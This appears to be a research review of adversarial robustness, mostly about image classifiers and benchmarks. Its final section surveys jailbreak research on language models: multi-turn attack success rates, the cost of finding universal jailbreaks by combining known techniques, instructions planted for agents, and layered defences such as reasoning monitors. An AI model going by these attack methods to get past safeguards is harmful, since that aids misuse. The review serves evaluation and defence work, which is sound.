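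A simple calculation shows how common attacks must be before a robust network makes fewer mistakes overall. Suppose that an ordinary network fails on every attacked image, that $C$ is the clean accuracy the robust network gives up, and that $R$ is its robust accuracy. The two make equally many mistakes when the share of attacked images is

$$q = \frac{C}{C+R}$$

The CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy has clean accuracy 5.82 points below the record, so $q$ is about 7%. It makes fewer mistakes than the record holder only if more than one image in 14 is attacked. For MixedNUTS, $q$ is about 6%. On ImageNet, the leading robust network has clean accuracy 12.38 points below the record, so $q$ is 17%, and MixedNUTS lowers it to 14%.

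Few systems face attacks that often, but a mistake under attack may do more harm than an ordinary one, because the attacker chooses when to cause it and may profit from it, for example by getting a banned image past a filter. If it does 100 times as much harm, the CIFAR-10 network is worth using once about one image in 1,300 is attacked. Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium, and argues that a firm might accept a model that loses 2 points but find one that loses 10 points unusable.

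The calculation favours robust networks by assuming that every attacker stays within the perturbation limit. Yang and colleagues caution that changes within this limit are a small part of what an attacker could do to an image, and a network trained to resist them may protect much less against the rest.

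## How much of the remaining gap comes from the test itself?

Probably about a quarter of the remaining gap between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the test, judging mainly by one small study. The test counts a network as wrong whenever an attack makes it predict a label other than the original. That is fair only if the attacked image still shows the original object, but some show a different object or none at all. People mislabel these invalid adversarial images too, so a classifier that labeled images as people do could not score 100%.

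### How eight steps can change what an image shows

A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so an ear or a beak may take up only a handful of them. An animal may also be barely brighter than its background. Suppose a deer has a brightness of 130 and the grass behind it 118. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can darken the deer by 6 and brighten the grass by 6, which erases the outline. The attacker can also create a false edge 16 steps high by brightening one of two equally bright neighbouring areas by 8 and darkening the other by 8. Random noise rarely does either, because its changes do not line up along an outline.

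An attack can fool an ordinary network by reversing fragile patterns alone, but to fool a robust network it has to change features that both the network and people rely on, such as outlines and textures. Bartoldson and colleagues found that AutoAttack had altered edges, textures and colours in the images that fooled their best network. Some images had gained features of birds, deer or dogs.

The weaker attack used in training can have the same effect. Ten steps of PGD turned one picture of a horse into an image that could pass for either a horse or a dog, and a network trained on such an image has to learn to label it a horse.

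### The human study

Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked images that their network with 73.71% robust accuracy mislabelled. Three people and GPT-4 each assigned every image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then labelled the unaltered versions. On the attacked images, the people averaged 1,675 correct labels (64%), and GPT-4 got 1,160 right (44%).

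An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. The rule allows for lucky guesses, since someone guessing among ten classes is right about one time in ten. Under this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid, so 28% of the network's mistakes were on invalid images. On 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they seem to show the wrong object clearly. The other invalid images show no clear object.

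To estimate how people would do on the whole test set, the researchers assumed that they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. Adding 1,675 gives 9,046 out of 10,000. They then left out the invalid images and repeated the calculation for the remaining 9,273:

| | All 10,000 images (%) | Without the 727 invalid images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| Average person | 90.46 | 96.46 |
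| Difference (points) | 16.75 | 16.97 |

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score by 5.78 points, which is 22% of the 25.79 points between it and the best clean accuracy. It raises the human score by 6.00 points, so the network remains about 17 points behind people. Invalid images help explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but not why the network does worse than people.

The human score matches the ceiling from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws, and they took this as support for both results. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ceiling is an extrapolation and the human score depends on attacks against one particular network.

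### Weak points of the study

The three raters belonged to the research team and knew that every image had fooled the network. The web page they used showed how often they had agreed with the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged that three was a small number, and put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could check the result.

Some of the images were hard to label before any attack. The raters scored about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which puts their clean score at 85% if the drop is a proportion, or 89% if it is in percentage points. Each person would then have mislabelled 300 to 400 of the 2,629 images even without the attack. The attack accounts for the other 560 to 660 mistakes, about 6 points of accuracy on the whole test set. AutoAttack also does not change the 632 images that the network already mislabelled, so almost a quarter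 of the "attacked" images were probably unaltered.

Choosing images because a network failed on them also tends to select mislabeled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult for networks, are mislabeled. The share cannot be that high here, because the raters agreed with at least 85% of the original labels on the clean versions. But some of the 727 invalid images may have been mislabeled from the start.

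The raters never saw the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. If AutoAttack changed what some of those images show, people would no longer give them their original labels, and the network should not get credit for doing so. The study could remove invalid images from the network's failures but not from its successes, so the 79.49% may be too high.

Finally, AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the people. A search aimed at people would presumably find more changes that fool them. The human score of 90.46% is therefore not a robust accuracy, and the 17-point difference overstates how much more robust people are. Similarly, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, GPT-4's 44% on images made to fool another network does not make it the more robust of the two.

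### Do small changes alter what people see?

A larger experiment supports the main finding. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs under the l-2 rule and showed them to 119 online participants for 0.2 seconds each. Participants chose among nine animal classes. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect, but changes of length 30 designed to fool an adversarially trained network stopped participants from choosing the original class about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong class, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so short viewing time does not explain the result.

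The experiment also made a fairer comparison than the CIFAR-10 study. Gaziv and colleagues tested the altered images on a second robust network, trained separately from the one they had attacked, so the attack targeted neither the people nor this network. People needed changes about twice as large as this network did to be misled as often. By this measure, people are more robust than such networks but can still be misled.

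A length of 30 is about five times the largest change that the leaderboard allows on ImageNet. These photographs have 150,528 colour values, and moving each one by the permitted 4 steps gives a length of about 6. Participants began to choose the intended wrong class more than 10% of the time at a length of about 9. Invalid images may therefore be rarer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although the gap between clean and robust accuracy is wider on ImageNet. However, today's best networks are more robust than the ones in this experiment, and attacks on them may mislead people with smaller changes.

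Fort, who devised the multi-resolution defence with Lakshminarayanan, reported a similar effect at the usual CIFAR perturbation limit. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), he writes that a lecture audience shown attacked images mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as his network had. This is weak evidence, since it rests on two images and a short list of possible answers, and he was defending his own method.

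*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls the existence of human adversarial examples "exceedingly unlikely". It defines them strictly: a small change must be able to make any image, such as a picture of bananas, look like any chosen class, such as a crocodile. The 60% success rate falls short of that. But a test can be unfair even if people have no adversarial examples in this strict sense, because it is enough that some altered images no longer match their labels.

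Robust networks can share some mistakes with people without seeing as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched one network and not the other. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were a little over halfway from guessing to human agreement.

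### Networks that ignore real changes

If the limit on pixel changes is large enough to allow changes to what an image shows, training for robustness within that limit teaches a network to ignore real differences between classes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on handwritten digits from MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered digits to look like different ones and showed them to 40 people, counting a digit as changed if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, an automatic method changed 21 of 100 digits. With a limit of 0.4 it changed 37, and one of the researchers, editing by hand, changed 88%.

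They then tested a network mathematically guaranteed to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but it covered images that had changed into different digits. On those images, an undefended network agreed with people more often than the robust ones did.

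These results also weaken the argument by Yang and colleagues that image classes are far apart. They measured a distance of 188 steps on MNIST, which would allow a perfect robust classifier at any limit up to half that distance, or 94 steps. Yet changes of 0.3, about 77 steps, altered what people saw in a fifth of the digits.

### Is 8/255 the wrong limit?

The limit of 8/255 is a convention, and researchers have often judged by eye what people will notice. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats changes to CIFAR-10 images as barely detectable up to 16/255, and as severely altering the class at 30/255. But in human trials described in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people noticed the changes more than 80% of the time at 8/255, and most of the time from 4/255 upwards. People can notice a change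 and still see the same object, so these results do not show how many images are invalid.

The right limit also depends on the network under attack. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues collected examples of attacks that changed the class of natural images, all of which needed changes of 16/255 or more. One made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the problem would spread from MNIST to other images once networks became robust enough. Four years later, attacks on a much more robust network produced invalid images at 8/255. The test therefore probably becomes less fair as networks improve, and an 8/255 score from 2018 is probably based on fewer invalid images than one from 2024.

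A smaller limit on how much an attack can change an image would produce fewer invalid images. They should already be rarer under the l-2 limit, which is tighter, but the best network there still scores 14.53 points below the clean record. If few of the images that fool that network are invalid, most of the gap is a real weakness.

However, a limit small enough to exclude every change of class also excludes harmless changes that a good classifier should withstand, according to Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They show a photograph of rose hips altered by noise, motion blur and stronger colour, and the fruit is still recognisable despite changes of up to 240/255.

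### What a corrected test would look like

Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the current attack but having people identify the invalid images so they can be removed from the score. Because the attack produces different images for each network, people would have to repeat this work for every new leaderboard entry. It would be sounder to have independent raters label a random sample of all the attacked images, including those the network got right, mixed with unaltered ones. If 7% were invalid, a sample of 1,000 attacked images would estimate that share to within about 1.6 percentage points.

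Some recent tests already include a human check. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns and scored above 93% at every level of difficulty, which confirms that the objects remained visible, though they saw only 25 images per level. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a standard procedure for asking people whether an image looks modified, which measures how noticeable an attack is but not whether it changes the image's true class.

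*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends replacing the single limit with a curve. For each image $k$, the tester searches for the smallest change $\delta_k^\star$ that makes the network wrong, and then reports the share of images that survive every limit:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\|\delta_k^\star\| > \epsilon\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the smallest harmful change is larger than $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. A reader could then compare networks at values of $\epsilon$ where nearly every image is still valid. The curve makes a ranking depend less on one choice of $\epsilon$, but it does not identify the invalid images.

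Muthukumar and colleagues instead change the way the test measures size. Their measure, called Projected Displacement, counts only movement towards another class:

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here $u$ is a direction that leads from image $x$ to a different class, $g(x,u)$ is the distance to that class along $u$, and $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far the change $\delta$ moves the image in that direction. A change that moves the image 3 units towards a class 10 units away has a threat of 0.3. Noise with a total length of 20 has a threat of only 0.05 if it moves the image 0.5 units towards that class. A test with a limit on $d$ could allow heavy noise and blur while excluding changes that turn one object into another.

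The directions are hard to find. Muthukumar and colleagues estimate them from training images of other classes, but in the MNIST results an image can change class without moving close to any of those training images. Measures based on neural networks are no more reliable, because attackers can fool those networks too. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure that always agrees with people's labels is as hard to build as a classifier that always does.

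## Do image models become robust as they become more capable?

Image models trained without adversarial examples get better at labelling new photographs as they grow and see more data, and mostly better at labelling blurred, noisy or partly covered ones. They do not become resistant to worst-case attacks. The ordinary network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of zero under both the l-2 and l-infinity rules. The ordinary networks that Bai and colleagues used in their mixtures were more accurate but no more robust.

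### Four ways to test the same network

Researchers test image networks on four kinds of input:

- **New photographs** come from the same source as the training images or from a harder one, and nobody alters them.
- **Common corruptions** are the kinds of damage that images suffer in ordinary use, such as blur, camera noise and bad weather.
- **Random perturbations** are small changes drawn by chance from within a fixed limit.
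- **Worst-case attacks** search within the same kind of limit for a change that makes this particular network fail.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019) distinguishes robustness to corruptions from robustness to attacks. It treats corruptions as events that occur with some frequency in the real world, so a network's score is an average over them. An attacker instead uses whichever change fools the network, however rarely that change occurs naturally.

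For $N$ test images $x_k$ with labels $y_k$ and a classifier $f$, the scores for random perturbations and worst-case attacks are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x_k+\delta)=y_k\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_k+\delta)=y_k\right]$$

If one in a million permitted changes to an image makes the network misclassify it, that image adds 0.999999 to the left-hand sum and 0 to the right-hand sum.

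RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy on corrupted images. The ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones from Gowal and colleagues compare as follows:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78 | 73.46 | 0.00 |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 images only | 85.29 | 76.37 | 57.14 |
| Adversarially trained, with extra photographs | 91.10 | 81.84 | 65.87 |

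The ordinary network keeps more than three-quarters of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, but its accuracy falls to zero under adversarial attack. RobustBench ranks both adversarially trained networks above it on corrupted images, although they are less accurate on clean ones.

### Random noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured what they call probabilistic robustness, the chance that a network's answer stays correct when the change to the image is random. They trained 229 networks on seven datasets, some in the ordinary way, some on randomly altered images and some on attacked ones. These are three of their CIFAR-10 networks, all with the same design:

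| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Noise up to 0.03 (%) | Noise up to 0.08 (%) | Noise up to 0.12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 76.19 | 47.07 |
| On randomly altered images | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 90.92 | 70.48 |
| On PGD attacks | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 97.89 | 94.85 |

The noise limits are fractions of the full colour range, so 0.03 is slightly less than 8/255 and 0.12 is about 31/255. Noise of the size attackers are allowed to use on CIFAR-10 hardly affects the ordinary network, so a more capable network has little room to improve at that noise level.

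The noise scores count only images that the network labelled correctly before the noise was added, which favours networks with low clean accuracy. Multiplying the scores by clean accuracy gives a rough score over the whole test set. With noise up to 0.03, the ordinary network gets about 92.6% right and the PGD-trained one 83.5%. With noise up to 0.08, the PGD-trained network does better, with 82.1% against 72.3%. A user who expects only slight random noise is therefore better off with the ordinary network.

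Zhang and colleagues also calculated a score that lies between the average and the worst case. It counts an image only if the network's label stays the same under at least a given share of the random changes. At a noise limit of 0.03, the ordinary network passes on 95.04% of its correctly labelled images when the required share is 90%, on 93.48% when it is 95%, and on 89.82% when it is 99%. Yet its robust accuracy is zero. For most images, the harmful changes are a tiny fraction of the permitted ones, so random sampling rarely finds them, but an attack that follows the gradient does.

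Training on random noise does not remove those rare changes. It raised scores under noise but left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero. A network trained with a related method, which uses the most harmful of several random draws, had 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0.0% under an attack with a different loss. Adversarial training protected networks from both random noise and attacks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training generally also makes networks resistant to random changes, but that training on random changes does not generally make them resistant to attacks.

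### Hard photographs and tailored attacks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. For image networks, they measured ability by ImageNet accuracy and calculated its Spearman correlation with two robustness scores. This correlation compares two rankings of the same networks. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

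Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that image networks often misclassify, had a correlation of 97.9% with ImageNet accuracy. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. ImageNet-A therefore ranks networks almost exactly as ordinary accuracy does and adds little information about them. Accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 had a correlation of −41.8% with ImageNet accuracy.

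A likely reason is that ImageNet-A is a fixed set of pictures, so a network that gets better at recognising objects will recognise more of them. PGD makes new images for each network to exploit that network's weaknesses, so progress on ImageNet-A does not help against PGD.

All 63 networks behind the −41.8% correlation had adversarial training. The figure shows that among such networks the more accurate ones tended to be less robust, but it does not show what happens to ordinary networks as they improve. It also seems to conflict with the RobustBench rankings, in which high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy tend to go together. The difference may be due to the limit on changes to the image, which was 8/255, twice the limit RobustBench uses on ImageNet. Networks trained against smaller changes usually have higher clean accuracy and do worse at 8/255, so mixing them with networks trained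 at 8/255 would produce a negative correlation.

Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlation between capability and robustness instead of relying on the usual arguments about it, which they call dubious on both sides. Some people expect vulnerability to adversarial examples to disappear as models become more capable, because a truly intelligent system would not fall for a trivial change to an image. Others reply that rare worst cases are separate from general ability, just as a person's resistance to poison has little to do with intelligence, and that even human vision has optical illusions.

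### Larger models and more data

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 image models, most of them trained without attacks. They had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests covered six categories:

- random shifts of colour, contrast and brightness
- two families of geometric patterns laid over the image
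- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds
- common corruptions
- drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of the objects

The score was the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that the model got wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, it fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the fitted line falls from about 36% to 23%.

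Most of the apparent benefit of data comes from model size, because larger models usually train on more images. In a fit that included both factors, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a benefit of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. The choice of images also mattered. The largest version of DINOv2, which trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

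These attacks use no knowledge of the model and apply the same patterns, backgrounds and corruptions to every model, so the success rate measures average performance on a list of difficult changes, not worst-case performance. The changes are also far larger than any l-infinity limit on the leaderboard allows. A low success rate here does not imply a robust accuracy above zero, and the researchers leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

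The results do contain a small step towards the worst case, since for some models the paper gives the success rate of all 24 attack settings separately. The average can be compared with the most damaging setting:

| Model | Training images | Average success rate (%) | Highest success rate of any setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2, base size | 1.2 million | 25.4 | 77.9 |
| BEiTv2, base size | 14 million | 20.1 | 69.0 |
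| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP data | 400 million | 27.1 | 83.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP data | 2.5 billion | 24.3 | 77.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DFN data | 2 billion | 24.0 | 87.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, EVA02 version | 2 billion | 18.5 | 69.8 |

For BEiTv2, the extra images reduced the average failure rate by about a fifth but the highest rate by only about a ninth. The model trained on the DFN data has a lower average failure rate than the one trained on 400 million MetaCLIP images, but it fails more often on its worst setting. Picking the worst of 24 fixed settings is a far weaker test than an attack that searches millions of combinations, but it is enough to change the ranking.

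One experiment also shows that clean accuracy can reveal little about robustness. The researchers covered photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes with a dense geometric pattern, which people could see through at every strength tested.

| Model | Accuracy without the pattern (%) | Accuracy under the strongest pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.90 | 26.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.72 | 59.49 |
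| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.34 | 69.12 |
| DINOv2, base size | 99.97 | 86.52 |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on patterned images | 99.85 | 87.16 |

Without the pattern, the accuracies of all five models are within 0.63 points of one another. The ordinary ResNet-50 is the second most accurate without the pattern but by far the least accurate with it. After three more passes through a training set in which half the images had a fainter, sparser pattern, it matched DINOv2, which has more than three times as many parameters. The improvement carried over to patterns with other shapes and densities, but not to patterns in unfamiliar colours.

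### Very small attacks on 144 models

Ordinary networks all score about zero against AutoAttack at the usual limits, but smaller limits can reveal differences between them. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), ran AutoAttack on 144 ImageNet models at limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 to look for a link between robustness and similarity to human vision. They used 105 benchmarks from BrainScore, a library of tests that compares image models with brains and behaviour. The benchmarks fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual system, and behavioural benchmarks compare its responses with people's. Engineering benchmarks, the closest of the three to general ability, score performance on tasks such as labelling ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photographs.

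They averaged each model's scores within a group and measured how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average explained:

| Perturbation limit | Neural (%) | Behavioural (%) | Engineering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 19.4 |
| 0.5/255 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| 1/255 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

More capable models resist the weakest attack somewhat better. The 19.4% of variation explained corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. But that attack changes colour values by at most a quarter of a step, which an ordinary image file can't store because its colour values are whole numbers. At a limit of one full step, the smallest change such a file can store, the engineering average explains 2.3% of the variation in robustness, which could easily be due to chance. None of the three averages has a statistically significant link with robustness at this limit.

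Some individual benchmarks correlated with robustness more closely than the averages did. Models were more robust if they relied on an object's shape more than its texture, or if they responded to textures as the visual system does. Hoak and colleagues see these properties as a route to more robust models. The evidence for that is weaker than the correlations suggest, because some links will appear by chance among 105 benchmarks and three limits, and because some of the 144 models had adversarial training. When the researchers mapped all the models by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster and the others were scattered. If the cluster consists mainly of adversarially trained models, their similarity to human vision may result from that training rather than cause their robustness. Adversarially trained models may also hide a stronger link between ability and robustness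 among ordinary models, since they combine high robustness with lower clean accuracy.

Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out all seven models with a front end designed to imitate the primary visual cortex, because these models altered or masked gradients and AutoAttack could not run on them. Earlier work reported that these models were more robust than others, but it may have overestimated their robustness.

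### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images together with text. The best known, CLIP, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into classes it was never specifically trained on, by checking which short description, such as "a photo of a dog", fits each picture best. Vision-language models handle a much wider range of pictures than a network trained on ImageNet alone, so they are a good test of whether broad ability brings robustness.

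Greater capability has not made CLIP robust. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences for these models, reports that a change of at most 1/255 is enough to make CLIP give a wrong answer. That is a quarter of the leaderboard's ImageNet limit and an eighth of its CIFAR-10 limit. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) likewise describes the performance of large vision-language models under attack as "limited".

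*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes two versions of CLIP and a related model, SLIP, on a small version of ImageNet with a two-step PGD attack at 1/255. Averaged over 16 datasets, three of the AutoAttack scores are 0.01%, 0.02% and 5.58%, presumably those of the models before this training. The other three are 20.40%, 30.54% and 30.58%. The higher averages hide large differences between datasets, with one model scoring 76.83% on one and 0.00% on another.

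Making the models larger does not seem to help either. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested CLIP models up to ViT-g/14, one of the largest versions, on ImageNet with AutoAttack's first two attacks at 2/255, and also attacked them through text. CLIP models have an image encoder and a text encoder, and only models in which both had been made robust resisted both kinds of attack. The largest model did worse on ImageNet than its size would suggest, possibly because it was trained on smaller batches of images.

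These results apply to CLIP and its close relatives. Newer chat models that accept images are much larger and are trained in other ways, so their accuracy under the same attacks could differ. But some of them process images with a CLIP-type component, and an attack that changes this component's output could also cause errors in the rest of the model.

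## Does the lag carry over to language models?

Language models are also less reliable under attack than on ordinary tasks, but the lag varies too much between models to predict its size from image benchmark results. When Cisco tested 15 models in May 2026, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages ranged from 8% to 88% across models. In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models and found reliable attacks on two of them for under $300 each, but none on the other two.

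### The argument from image classifiers

Nobody has solved robustness on CIFAR-10, even though the dataset is simple, fixed and well studied. Language models face a broader problem with no clear limits, so one argument is that their reliability under attack should trail their ability too. Bartoldson and colleagues made a cautious version of this argument in 2024, writing that the lack of a strong defence for so simple a dataset "suggests" that it may be impractical or even impossible to make foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) robust. They offered this as a reason to study CIFAR-10, not as a finding.

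Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since 2018, though the benchmark remains unsolved. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes a harsher assessment from Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many early image defences: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

Language models also face a broader problem. Adversarial training requires specifying which changes an attacker may make. For images, the perturbation limit does this, but a person attacking a language model can write anything. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a developer can judge whether a given rewording still asks for something forbidden, but cannot search all possible rewordings in advance. Developers therefore train against known attacks, and attackers find new ones. It can also be hard to define a successful attack,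 since human graders often disagree about whether an answer contains enough detail to be harmful.

But a broader problem does not always make defense harder. The conclusion also wrongly assumes that attackers and defenders have the same powers in both settings.

### What a hosted model can do that a classifier cannot

RobustBench gives the attacker full access to the network and requires the classifier to label every image. A company that runs a language model on its own servers usually shows users only the model's answers. The model can also refuse, which is the right response to a dangerous request.

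The company can add defences outside the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's report on its July test, recommends several layers: filters on user inputs and the model's answers, monitors that read its intermediate reasoning, and detectors that watch its internal activity. If three independent layers each missed one attack in ten, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. Real layers share some weaknesses, so the gain is smaller.

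A company can respond to attacks on its language model, whereas a RobustBench network stays the same after its test. The company can block accounts that keep attacking the model. It can also usually fix a jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent) once it learns of it, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. OpenAI says it trained its GPT-6 Astra model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk.

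Language model failures also differ in severity, whereas CIFAR-10 accuracy counts mistaking a cat for a dog the same as mistaking it for a truck. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on added capability, the most important measure.

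These defences mostly disappear when a developer publishes the model's parameters. The attacker then has the same access as in the image test and can also alter the model to remove its safeguards. Davies (2025) reported much less progress in defending such models in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Agents, which use a language model to browse websites, send emails or run programs, are also harder to protect because they read text written by strangers. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page without having an account that the company could block. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, another talk, describes a month-long public contest with more than two million attempts to make agents break their rules. Attackers succeeded about 60,000 times, roughly 3% of attempts, and succeeded against every agent.

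### Fifteen models under repeated attack

The Cisco study supports the claim that language models lag under attack. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models whose parameters are not public. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to earlier answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim:

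| Model | Developer | Single prompts (%) | Multi-turn attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | xAI | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | xAI | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91 | 30.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05 | 7.89 |

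A low rate on single prompts did not guarantee a low rate under multi-turn attack. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold, while the rates of all three Amazon models fell by at least 26 points. The two tests differed in content as well as format, so these changes do not isolate the effect of persistence.

The more capable model was not more resistant either. Multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61%). Each model faced about 470 such attacks, so a rate near 25% is uncertain by about 4 points, much less than the gap between GPT-5.4 and the smaller models.

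The figures understate the weakness in one way, because Cisco's rate is an average over attempts, while robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if any attack on it succeeds. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 11.16% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others.

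In other ways the figures overstate it. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that companies add to their products and deliberately included difficult prompts. Some of these were requests for profanity or specialised advice, which are far less serious than requests for help with a weapon. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* quotes Chang as saying that added safeguards "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

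### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI tested models through the developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those included. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and generated 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced tester built another 500 by hand. They used these combinations to request help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

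They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five areas. Combinations had to pass two smaller screening tests first. The cost is an estimate of what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost |
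|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

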